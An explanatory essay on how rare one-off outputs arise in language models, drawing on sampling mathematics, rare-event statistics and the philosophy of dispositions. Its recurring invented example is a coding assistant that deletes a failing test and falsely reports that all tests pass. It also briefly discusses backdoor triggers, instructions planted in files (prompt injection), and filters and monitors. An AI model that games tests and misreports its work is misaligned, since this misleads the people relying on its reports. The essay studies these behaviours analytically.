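# Explaining rare one-off behaviour in neural networks whose general tendencies are unchanged

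## How a language model produces one output

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay the same while people use the network. A language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and most current chatbots and coding assistants are built around one. Such a system behaves in much the same way from day to day, and its developers can usually describe its tendencies fairly well. Occasionally, it produces a single output very unlike its usual ones and then returns to its usual behaviour, even though its weights haven't changed. That output is harder to explain than a general tendency because there is only one instance to examine and developers deliberately build some randomness into the system.

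### From context to token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and similar fragments from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model produces each new token from its entire input, called the context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, documents, tool results, and the text the model has already generated. The network uses the context to compute successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations at the last position in the text yield a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

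This part of the process involves no dice. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the same context, weights and numerical conditions give the same scores. (In a busy data centre the numerical conditions shift slightly, so outputs can vary even with random sampling switched off.) Chance comes in at the next step. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

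$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually change. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores stay the same throughout, and only the temperature changes:

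| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A program called the decoder then picks a token. It can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, but more often it samples. To sample, it divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then generates a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose segment contains it. In the example, at temperature 1, the agent would deny the request about once in fifty tries, even if nothing about the model or the customer changed.

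Real one-off outputs involve much smaller probabilities. Suppose one token has nearly all the probability and another has a score 10 points lower. At temperature 1, the lower-scoring token has a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or 4.5 in 100,000. At temperature 0.5, the gap doubles and the probability falls to $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but many decoders do because they discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Whether a very improbable token can appear at all therefore depends partly on decoder settings that are separate from the weights.

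### From tokens to a run

Once the decoder has picked a token, the system appends it to the context and repeats the computation. A run is one complete generation from a given context, including any tool calls and any chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. The reasoning tokens are sampled like any others and become part of the context for everything after them. In an agent, a system that uses a model to take actions with tools, a few tokens can determine which tool the software calls, and therefore what happens in the world.

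The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write it as

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1} p(x_{\tau+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ is the prompt. These products shrink quickly. If every token in a run has a probability of 0.9, a run of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and one of 2,000 tokens about 3 in $10^{92}$. By that measure almost every long answer is a freak event, including the dullest. It makes little sense, then, to call an output rare because its exact wording was improbable. What can be rare in a useful sense is a kind of output, and the probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that belong to it.

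A single output can have a high probability even when outputs of its kind are rare. Dorman and colleagues studied a tiny model trained on children's stories and searched for completions that scored as very hard to read. Many were highly repetitive, including a story that broke down into one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gave such texts high probabilities as individual completions, presumably because each repetition makes the next easy to predict. They were still very rare as a group because there are so many possible ordinary stories, each improbable on its own. Readers therefore can't reliably judge how improbable a text was from how odd it looks.

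A disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, comes down for a model to sums of this sort: how probable the behaviour is in each context. The probability can be tiny and still matter. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million per run, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in a million runs and 95% in three million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same probability to argue that a model with a million queries a day would produce an average of one harmful output a day. That average is right, but about 37% of days would have none and about 26% would have two or more.

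Experiments by Angell and colleagues show that a single answer reveals little about what else a model might say. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The weights and requests were the same in both conditions. The sampled shares may be too high, because another model judged the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request even very rare misjudgements would add to the count.

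### The deleted test

In an invented example, customers use a company's coding assistant in 200,000 sessions over some weeks. Tests (small programs that check whether the code works) often fail during this kind of work, and the assistant normally repairs the code or reports that it could not. In one session, it deletes the failing test and reports that all tests pass. The same model ran in every session, and the company has a full record of what happened. Real coding agents sometimes remove or disable tests, probably much more often than this, but the example uses a low rate so that the case is a true one-off.

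The rate is also close to the lowest that developers can measure before release. OpenAI tests a model it plans to release by taking recorded conversations and replacing the old model's reply with one from the new model. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), includes a simulation based on roughly 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. If the assistant's true rate were one deletion in 200,000 sessions, a sample of that size would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one, so OpenAI could have run a careful test on that scale and seen none without being especially unlucky.

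### What "why did it do that?" can mean

Someone at the company will now ask why the assistant deleted the test. The question has at least three meanings, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

Asking why a model produced an output can mean asking why it did so now. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is always too large to tell in full. For example, an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver can together cause a car crash. Similarly, the assistant may have deleted the test because the test was failing, several repairs had not worked, and the decoder picked a particular token at a particular point.

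It can also mean "Why did this happen rather than the usual thing?" Lewis calls such questions contrastive, and many true explanations don't answer them. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, he could cite an invitation from Monash University, but not his liking for good philosophy and cool weather, which would equally have been reasons to visit Oxford. Similarly, the failing test doesn't answer this question if thousands of other sessions also had failing tests and ended normally. An answer has to name something that differed. Philosophers disagree about whether a contrastive explanation is possible if the only difference was the pseudo-random number. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events must accept contrastive ones too. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance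 Events*, argues that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and yet, in a sense, happen for no reason.

Finally, the question can mean why the model is capable of this at all. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, separates triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are why moving the mouse has this effect. For the assistant, the structuring causes include the training that shaped its weights and the software that gave it permission to delete files.

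Softmax alone gives every possible text some probability, so whether a model can produce a given text is a matter of degree. If the deletion command and the false report took thirty tokens, and each scored 10 points below the top token, their combined probability would be around 1 in $10^{130}$, which is too low for them ever to occur in practice. If only one token scored about 12 points below the top and the rest followed readily from it, the rate could be 1 in 200,000. A coherent one-off like the deleted-test session therefore needs weights that already make most of its tokens fairly probable given the tokens before them, although one token may have been bad luck.

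Five main factors could have set this session apart. The deletion may have been a rare draw, sampled even though it was improbable in that context. A fault in the computation may have produced scores that the weights do not normally give. The context may have contained a hidden trigger, a feature that sharply raises the probability of deletion although neither users nor testers recognise it as relevant. A trigger that somebody planted on purpose is called a backdoor. The context may also have been unusual in a way that is easy to understand once seen, such as a note in the project files calling the test obsolete. Finally, an early step, perhaps one sentence in the chain of thought, may have determined the rest of the run.

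A count of incidents cannot show whether the rarity came from random sampling or from an unusual context. One deletion in 200,000 sessions is equally consistent with every session carrying the same tiny risk and with a single session having a context that made deletion almost certain while the others carried no risk. Researchers who study rare behaviour often vary only the sampling or only the prompt. Angell and colleagues keep the request constant and sample many answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding and vary the prompts, so all the rarity they measure lies in the prompts. The company has the record of its session, so it can replay the session by running the same model on that context again. A thousand replays would almost certainly produce no second deletion if every session carried the same risk,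 but almost every replay would end in one if the context made deletion nearly certain.

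## Stable dispositions and how to tell that they have not changed

The company can learn about its session from a replay only if the model still has the dispositions it had when the session ran. This is hard to check because a disposition can exist for years without showing. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, and a coding assistant may be disposed to delete failing tests during weeks when no test fails.

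### What it is to have a disposition

The simplest definition looks at what would happen if the right conditions arose. Philosophers call it the simple conditional analysis:

*x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C.*

C stands for the conditions, or stimulus, and M for the response. On this view, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Gilbert Ryle and W. V. Quine both accepted the analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). It gives the right answer for most glasses but goes wrong when something interferes. Philosophers call the interfering things finks, masks and mimics.

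A fink changes the disposition at the moment of testing. C. B. Martin's example is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just before contact. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so it is live according to the simple analysis, although it is actually dead. A reverse device cuts off a live wire on contact. Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that this could be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker.

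A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but it would not break if someone knocked it. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In an example Lewis discusses, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. Striking the dish would leave it broken, yet most people would hesitate to call it fragile.

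Lewis repaired the analysis to deal with finks. He reasoned that a fragile glass has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that combines with the blow to break it. On his account, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B for which the following holds. For some later time t′, if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause r, and would be the complete cause as far as x's intrinsic properties go. The clause about keeping B handles finks. The circuit-breaker stops the wire from conducting, but the wire would conduct if it kept the property that lets it do so, so it counts as live.

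An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis requires a disposition to depend on intrinsic properties because he holds that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, must have the same dispositions. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother, so the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother.

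For a language model, the natural candidate for B is the weights together with the program that runs them. Lewis's principle about duplicates then lets the company learn about the copy that deleted the test by replaying the session on another copy of the same weights, though small numerical differences between machines make the match slightly inexact.

Masks and mimics remain counterexamples after the repair. The packed glass keeps its structure when someone knocks the box, yet it doesn't break. Lewis responded by describing the stimulus and the response more precisely: a poison kills anyone who swallows it without the antidote, and a fragile thing breaks by a direct and standard process that involves no angry bystander. Turyn (2021), in *On dispositional masks*, objects that indefinitely many things can mask a disposition, so the description would never be finished. Turyn adds that if the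 laws of nature involve real chance, even a perfectly specific description will not guarantee the response. Similarly, when a model's outputs are sampled, even the full context leaves many outputs possible, unless the conditions include the decoder's pseudo-random numbers.

### Interference around a model

A deployed model usually runs alongside other software that can interfere in all of these ways. Suppose a provider's system sends any dangerous-looking request to a second, more cautious model. A dangerous request then causes the system to stop using the weights that would have produced a harmful answer, much as contact with a conductor trips the circuit-breaker. The system as a whole has a finkish disposition to give harmful answers. The first model's own disposition is unchanged, but the system doesn't use that model to answer the request.

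A filter that blocks certain outputs is a mask. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box, and ask evaluators to be clear about whether they are measuring the glass alone or the glass and the box together. A mask can make a common tendency look like a one-off event. Suppose the coding assistant issues a command to delete a failing test in one session out of 200, and a filter stops all but one in 1,000 of those commands. In 200,000 sessions there would be about 1,000 attempts and one deletion, and the company could learn of the other attempts only from its log of blocked commands.

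Turyn proposes that a mask is anything that makes a disposition less likely to show, so a leaky filter like this one still counts as a mask. Whether something is a mask can't depend on how one case turned out, or nobody could identify a mask in advance. Turyn also distinguishes masks from chance. When a coin lands on heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land on tails. By the same reasoning, if one session in 200,000 goes wrong by chance, the assistant hasn't lost its disposition to repair code.

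Text that someone else wrote can make a model appear to have a particular disposition. If an attacker hides an instruction to delete the test in a file, and the assistant reads the file and obeys, the record may look like that of an assistant that deletes tests when it cannot fix the code. The session actually showed a tendency to follow instructions found in files, which is also a disposition, and perhaps a worse one, but not the one the company was worried about. The record is even more misleading if the attacker inserts words into the assistant's own side of the conversation, because the model never generated them.

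### Counting the conditions

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, gave up the search for one right condition and proposed that x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for the condition to come about, such as a fall from exactly one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness. The suitable proportion depends on the disposition and on the conversation. A glass packed in foam is fragile because it would break in plenty of other falls. The account also allows for degrees, which a single conditional does not, because it is simply true or false. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more cases.

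One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It withstands almost anything, but if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. One such case is far too few to make the block fragile. Likewise, a crystal glass that would survive exactly one kind of fall is still fragile.

Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall and a 1% chance of surviving. The exception could occur in any kind of fall, so it can't be set aside as an odd case, and it is not strictly true of any kind of fall that the object *would* break. Vetter therefore specifies each case so fully that it includes everything that happens, including chance events, and then counts the cases in which the object breaks. It breaks in about 99% of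 them, so it is fragile.

In models, the block's weak corner corresponds to a rare context, and a small chance present in every fall corresponds to a rare draw. Neither a proportion nor a count of incidents is enough to distinguish the two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there is no clear way to weigh the cases against each other, especially when there are infinitely many. For a deployed model, an obvious choice is to weight each context by how often users bring it about, but the result then depends on who the users are. In Lewis's example, Willie is dangerous to mess with only because his big brother protects him, so the danger is not Willie's own disposition. By the same reasoning, a quantity that changes with the users is not the model's own disposition.

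### Measuring a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues draw on this literature to argue that the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are dispositions, and that current evaluations fail to measure them. They write a disposition as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

which is the probability of a behaviour $v$ given the relevant features $\pi$ of the context and the system's own properties $\theta$. For a capability, the relevant features are the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in a sum. For a propensity they are incentives, such as whether a user offers a moral justification for a harmful request, or whether the context suggests that someone is monitoring. To measure either, a researcher would first say which system is under test and guess which features matter. The next steps are to put those features on a scale without looking at the system's results, vary them, and record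 how the probability changes. The outcome is a curve or a surface.

Most evaluations produce a single number. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight indicators into the tea, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, finds that five react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the figure depends on which indicators happened to be available. A score of 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems likewise depends on which problems were chosen, and it doesn't show which ones the model gets wrong or why. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, covers only the small fraction of contexts that the testers thought of. Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty don't help much if the only evidence of difficulty is that systems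 got the question wrong.

The paper's argument about what an average leaves out is persuasive, but an average can still be the right figure for some purposes. A company that wants to know how many tests its assistant will delete next month, with the same customers doing the same work, needs an average over their sessions. The paper also only sketches how to measure arithmetic and honesty, and reports no measurements of its own. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of a context most strongly bring out behaviours such as deception. This gap is serious for rare behaviour, because the feature that matters may be one that nobody thought to vary.

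Psychologists have had a similar argument about people, who behave so differently from one occasion to the next that some researchers doubted whether traits exist. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) treats a trait as a distribution of behaviours. In such research, participants carry a small computer for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, for instance scoring how extraverted it is from 1 to 7. Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than people's averages differed from each other. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another, so a person's general tendency could be judged very well from a week of behaviour but poorly from a single act. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) keeps this description of traits and adds an explanatory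 part.

*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes evidence that a person's behaviour can vary between situations in a stable pattern, an if-then profile that is lost when behaviour is averaged over situations. In a study at a summer camp, observers recorded children's behaviour in five situations over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so when another child made a friendly approach. A second child was most aggressive when others were friendly. The researchers subtracted the typical reaction to each situation, then compared each child's profile in one set of observations with the same child's profile in another. The two correlated at 0.47 on average for verbal aggression, though only at 0.19 for prosocial talk. They would not have resembled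 each other if only noise had remained.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) applies both ideas to language models in one equation, $Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$, where behaviour is the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. A one-off output can come from the response to the situation or from noise while the stable level remains unchanged. It is unclear how large that level is in models. *EigenBench* (2025), a test of how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, ran five models under each of five persona prompts. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for 21%, though the model's share would presumably have been larger if the personas had been more similar. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers dozens of models, attributes most of their apparent personality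 to the instruments that researchers borrow from human psychology.

### Three senses of "unchanged"

Someone who says that a model has not changed may mean that its weights are the same, that its probability of the behaviour in each context is the same, or that the behaviour occurs in the same share of all runs. One of these can change while another stays the same.

The weights are the easiest thing to check for anyone who has them. Hashing the file gives a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if any number in the file does. Customers who use a model over the internet can't do this and have to trust the provider.

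The same weights can produce different probabilities under different decoder settings. In the customer-support example, raising the temperature alone made a denied request far more likely. A retrained model has new weights but might still delete tests exactly as often as before in every context. To find out, the company would have to run both versions many times on the same contexts.

The average rate also depends on how people use the model:

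$$R = \sum_c u(c)\,p(c)$$

Here $u(c)$ is the share of sessions that have context $c$, and $p(c)$ is the probability of the behaviour in that context. Suppose the assistant deletes a failing test with a probability of one in a million in ordinary sessions, but one in 100 if the project files contain a note that the test is obsolete. Such notes are very rare at first, but become more common when a customer with a lot of old code signs up.

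| | Probability of deletion | Share of sessions before | Share of sessions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.96% | 99% |
| Sessions with an "obsolete" note | 1 in 100 | 0.04% | 1% |
| **Expected deletions in 200,000 sessions** | | **1.0** | **20.2** |

The average rate has risen twentyfold, but the weights and the probability in each kind of session are unchanged. Anyone who looked only at the incident count would think the model had got worse.

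The incident count can also stay the same when the model's dispositions have changed. A new version might ignore such notes entirely but delete tests in five out of every million ordinary sessions. With the original mix of customers, it would delete about one test per 200,000 sessions, as the old version did.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose that before release the company ran the assistant in 10,000 test sessions and saw no deletions. The later deletion does not show that the assistant changed, because a low, constant deletion rate could also produce no deletions in 10,000 sessions.

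With a probability $p$ per session, the chance of seeing no deletion in $n$ independent sessions is, as before, $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 10,000 sessions contain no deletions, the upper limit on the deletion rate is about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A rate that high would produce an average of 60 deletions in 200,000 sessions, but the company saw one.

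The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above the limit, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The true rate may be far below the limit. At a true rate of one in 200,000, the test would have had about a 95% chance of finding nothing. To lower the limit to one in 200,000, the company would need about 600,000 clean sessions.

The company can also compare the test with later use directly. If the rate of deletions was the same in both, a single deletion would most likely occur in use, because 200,000 of the 210,000 sessions, or about 95%, were customers' sessions. It would take 62 deletions in use, and none in the test, for the chance of such a split to fall below 5%. A longer history would make a change easier to detect. If the company also had records of 200,000 earlier customer sessions with no deletions, five deletions in the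 later period would be enough. If the rate had not changed, the chance of all five occurring in the later period would be one in 32, compared with one in two for a single deletion.

All this assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand sessions made up of 50 tasks, each run 200 times, give much less information about a behaviour that depends on the task. In the extreme case, where a task either always leads to a deletion or never does, the company has only 50 observations, and the limit is about 6%. A test with no "obsolete" notes also puts no limit on the rate of deletions in sessions that have one. Even 10,000 sessions drawn from the original customers would include only about four with such a note, and if one in 100 such sessions led to a deletion, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in those four.

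## Chance as the explanation of one output

The incident count alone isn't enough to determine whether the deleted test was just bad luck, even if the company has checked that the assistant's weights and decoder settings are the same as before.

### Rare draws and rare contexts

The formula for the average rate shows two ways for a behaviour $b$ to be rare. With $x$ for the context, it reads

$$P(b)=\sum_x P(x)\,P(b\mid x)$$

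The probability of a behaviour $b$ in a session is $\sum_x P(x)\,P(b\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is the share of sessions with context $x$ and $P(b\mid x)$ is the probability of the behaviour in that context. This sum is small if the behaviour is improbable in every context, so that any occurrence is a rare draw, or if the contexts that make it probable are rare. Most models probably have some risk of each kind.

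In a deterministic classifier, a behaviour is rare only because few inputs produce it. An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so $P(b\mid x)$ is either 0 or 1, and $P(b)$ is the share of pictures that get the label. If the network labels one dog photo in a million as a loaf of bread, something about that photo causes the error, and the same photo will get the same label tomorrow. A language model under greedy decoding works the same way.

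Railton (1978) gives a medical example in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*. Lymph glands swell in 99% of cases of infectious mononucleosis. The exceptions might come from a process that randomly fails 1% of the time in everyone, or from a condition that 1% of patients have and that always prevents swelling. Doctors can't give one patient the disease a thousand times in exactly the same bodily state to find out which. Running a language model many times on the same input, the equivalent experiment, is fairly easy.

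### Replaying the session

A replay keeps the original settings but uses new random numbers. For a coding agent, the company also has to restore the project files. The replay should start from the beginning of the session, because one that starts halfway keeps text the assistant has already written, which may have settled the outcome.

Suppose ordinary sessions account for 2 deletions per million sessions. Suppose also that one session in 100,000 has a special context in which the assistant deletes the test 30% of the time, which adds 3 per million. The total is 5 per million, or one in 200,000. Before any replay, there is therefore a 60% chance that the deletion came from a special context.

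The company now replays the session ten times and sees no deletion. In a special context, the chance of that is $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.028. In an ordinary context, it is almost exactly 1. The probability that the context was special falls to

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.028}{0.6\times 0.028+0.4\times 1}\approx 0.04$$

A real company would not know the starting odds, but whatever they are, ten clean replays divide the odds of a 30% context by about 35. If exactly one of the ten replays had ended in a deletion, the odds of a special context would have risen to about 9,000 to 1.

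Incidents are more likely to happen in the contexts that favour them, so a replay of an incident is much more likely to show the behaviour than a randomly chosen session is. In the example, a single replay has about an 18% chance of ending in a deletion (60% of 30%), compared with one in 200,000 for a random session. In general, the expected rate in replays of an incident is

$$\frac{\sum_x P(x)\,P(b\mid x)^2}{\sum_x P(x)\,P(b\mid x)}$$

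This is never lower than the average rate, and it equals the average rate only if every context carries the same risk.

Replays are much worse at finding weaker influences. Suppose the special contexts lead to a deletion only 1% of the time but occur in 3 sessions out of 10,000, so they still add 3 in a million to the average rate. Such a context makes a deletion 2,000 times as probable as average, and the company would want to know about it. Yet ten replays would show no deletion about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The table gives the probability that the context was special after different numbers of replays with no deletion.

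| Clean replays | Special contexts lead to deletion 30% of the time | Special contexts lead to deletion 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 58% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 300 | practically 0 | 7% |

A context that raises the probability of a deletion to one in 1,000, 200 times the average, would take about 3,000 replays to detect. Replays without a deletion therefore can't establish that an output was purely a rare draw. They only limit how much the context can have raised the probability, unless the company uses one of the methods for estimating very small rates that need less computation.

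*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used replays to check whether an agent's harmful acts were flukes. The agent was Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, operating a computer. The researchers had altered harmless instructions in ways that led the agent to do harm, and they reran 152 of these cases five times each. Harm recurred at least once in 87.5% of the cases and occurred in 57.6% of all the new runs. They concluded that the harm was systematic, which seems right for most of the cases, though all 152 came from only eight tasks. The risk also varied widely between cases. If every case had carried the same 57.6% risk per run, about two of the 152 would have had five harmless runs, but 19 did. Even those 19 may not have been flukes, since five harmless runs are compatible with a risk as high as 45% per run.

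Real incidents also often recur when researchers recreate the situation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt 108 reported incidents involving AI agents and ran each of five current models three times on every incident. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of these sessions but in only 0% to 1% of matched control sessions, so much of the risk came from the situation. If nothing goes wrong in a rebuilt incident, the reconstruction may lack a detail that mattered in the original, or three runs may be too few. With a 10% risk of harm per run, all three runs would be harmless 73% of the time. The researchers reran 15 of the incidents 30 times each with one model to check whether the outcomes held up.

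The right number of replays depends on how rare the behaviour is in its context. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least ten samples per prompt before deciding whether to deploy a model. Its data come from harmful requests that models sometimes refuse and sometimes obey. When a model obeyed at all, it typically took about two tries, so ten samples are plenty for such prompts. They are far too few for rarer behaviour, and can even rank models in the wrong order. Angell and colleagues found that a Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but no longer did after 1,000 samples per request.

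OpenAI has also replayed a small set of cases from internal use to test a new monitoring system. If the monitor raises no alarm during a replay, someone has to read the new run to find out whether the monitor missed something or the model behaved well this time.

### Can chance explain an improbable event?

Suppose the company runs 300 clean replays and concludes that the deletion was a rare draw. A manager might complain that "it was chance" is no explanation at all. There is a serious argument for this:

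1. To explain an event is to cite facts that made it highly probable.
2. The deletion was highly improbable, given everything that came before it.
3. The deletion therefore has no explanation.

The philosopher Carl Hempel defended the requirement that a statistical explanation make the outcome highly probable. Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* discusses Hempel's example of John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he received penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. This explanation gives people good reason to expect the recovery, but it would not explain why a treated patient stayed ill.

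The deletion was improbable if it happened in an ordinary session, where the risk is 2 in a million, but not if it happened in a special one, where the risk is 30%. The figure of one in 200,000 is an average over both kinds of session. Railton argues that such an average can make an explanation false, not merely vague. He imagines that the atoms of a radioactive element come in two hidden types with different decay rates. An explanation that gave each atom the average rate would be wrong, because no atom has that rate. Explaining the deletion as a one in 200,000 chance is wrong for the same reason.

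Hempel's requirement of high probability also matters here, because the deletion may really have been a rare draw, and even a probability of 30% would not satisfy him. Salmon shows that high probability is not enough to explain a result. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills will not become pregnant, and a person who takes vitamin C will almost certainly get over a cold within a week. Neither treatment explains the result, because the result would have been just as probable without it. Salmon concludes that an explanation has to cite facts that affect the probability of the result.

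To argue that a low probability can explain an outcome, Railton uses a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. If the wheel is truly random, it would be strange if its stopping on red had an explanation and its stopping on black had none, since the same process produces both. Stranger still, under Hempel's rule the wheel's stopping at any particular red stop would have no explanation, though it has to stop somewhere. The rule would also leave almost every long answer from a language model without an explanation, because its exact wording is extremely improbable.

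Railton's account has four parts. The first is a law, derived from a theory of the mechanism, that anything of a certain kind has probability $p$ of doing a certain thing. The second is that the particular object was of that kind at the time, and the third is that it therefore had probability $p$ of doing the thing. The fourth is a note of whether it did. His main example is a uranium-238 atom that emits an alpha particle. These atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so any one of them is extremely unlikely to decay in a given short interval. Under classical physics the decay is impossible, because the particle has far too little energy to get over the barrier around the nucleus. Under quantum mechanics the particle has a tiny probability of passing through the barrier. Railton says this explains "why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did."

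For the assistant, the law would be that a model with these weights and settings has a 2 in a million chance of deleting the test in this context. Softmax and sampling explain how probabilities turn into tokens, but much less theory explains why the weights give the deletion that probability. Physicists can derive uranium's decay rate from an equation, whereas the company has to measure its assistant's deletion rate by running the model.

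*Probable Explanation* (Mellor 1976) defends a version of Hempel's requirement. Mellor's main objection to Richard Jeffrey's opposing view is that nothing can explain an event if it would have explained the event's absence equally well. Smoking may help explain why someone got lung cancer, but it would be odd to cite smoking to explain why someone else didn't. Jeffrey accepted that the explanation would be the same either way. He thought that if ten tosses of a coin all land tails, there is nothing more to learn about why once we know that the process is random and what its probabilities are.

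Mellor replies that chance may explain some features of an event and not others. There was a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that the ten tosses would not all be heads, so the coin's randomness explains why they weren't, but it does not explain why they were all tails. Similarly, if the assistant makes a deletion in 5 of every million sessions on average, a million sessions have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. By Mellor's standard, chance explains very well why the company had a deletion at some point in a million sessions, but not why it happened in this particular session.

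Other philosophers have looked at which theories scientists accept. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues from statistical physics that they do. For example, the theory makes it overwhelmingly probable that gas held on one side of a box by a partition will spread through the whole box when someone removes the partition. Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, replies that biologists favoured theories that gave correct probabilities, whether high or low. In Mendelian genetics, for instance, two brown-eyed parents who each carry one blue-eye allele have a one in four chance of a blue-eyed child. Clatterbuck's standard seems better for judging accounts of a model. A company that always preferred the account that made the incident most probable would blame a special context after every deletion, and in the example it would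 be wrong 40% of the time.

Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, rejects both sides of this dispute. He holds that a theory can explain why an outcome had a certain probability, but that the probability, however high, never explains the outcome. On his view, an explanation has to cite something that made a difference to the outcome. If the probability of the deletion had been 3 in a million instead of 2, it might or might not have happened, so the outcome did not depend on that number.

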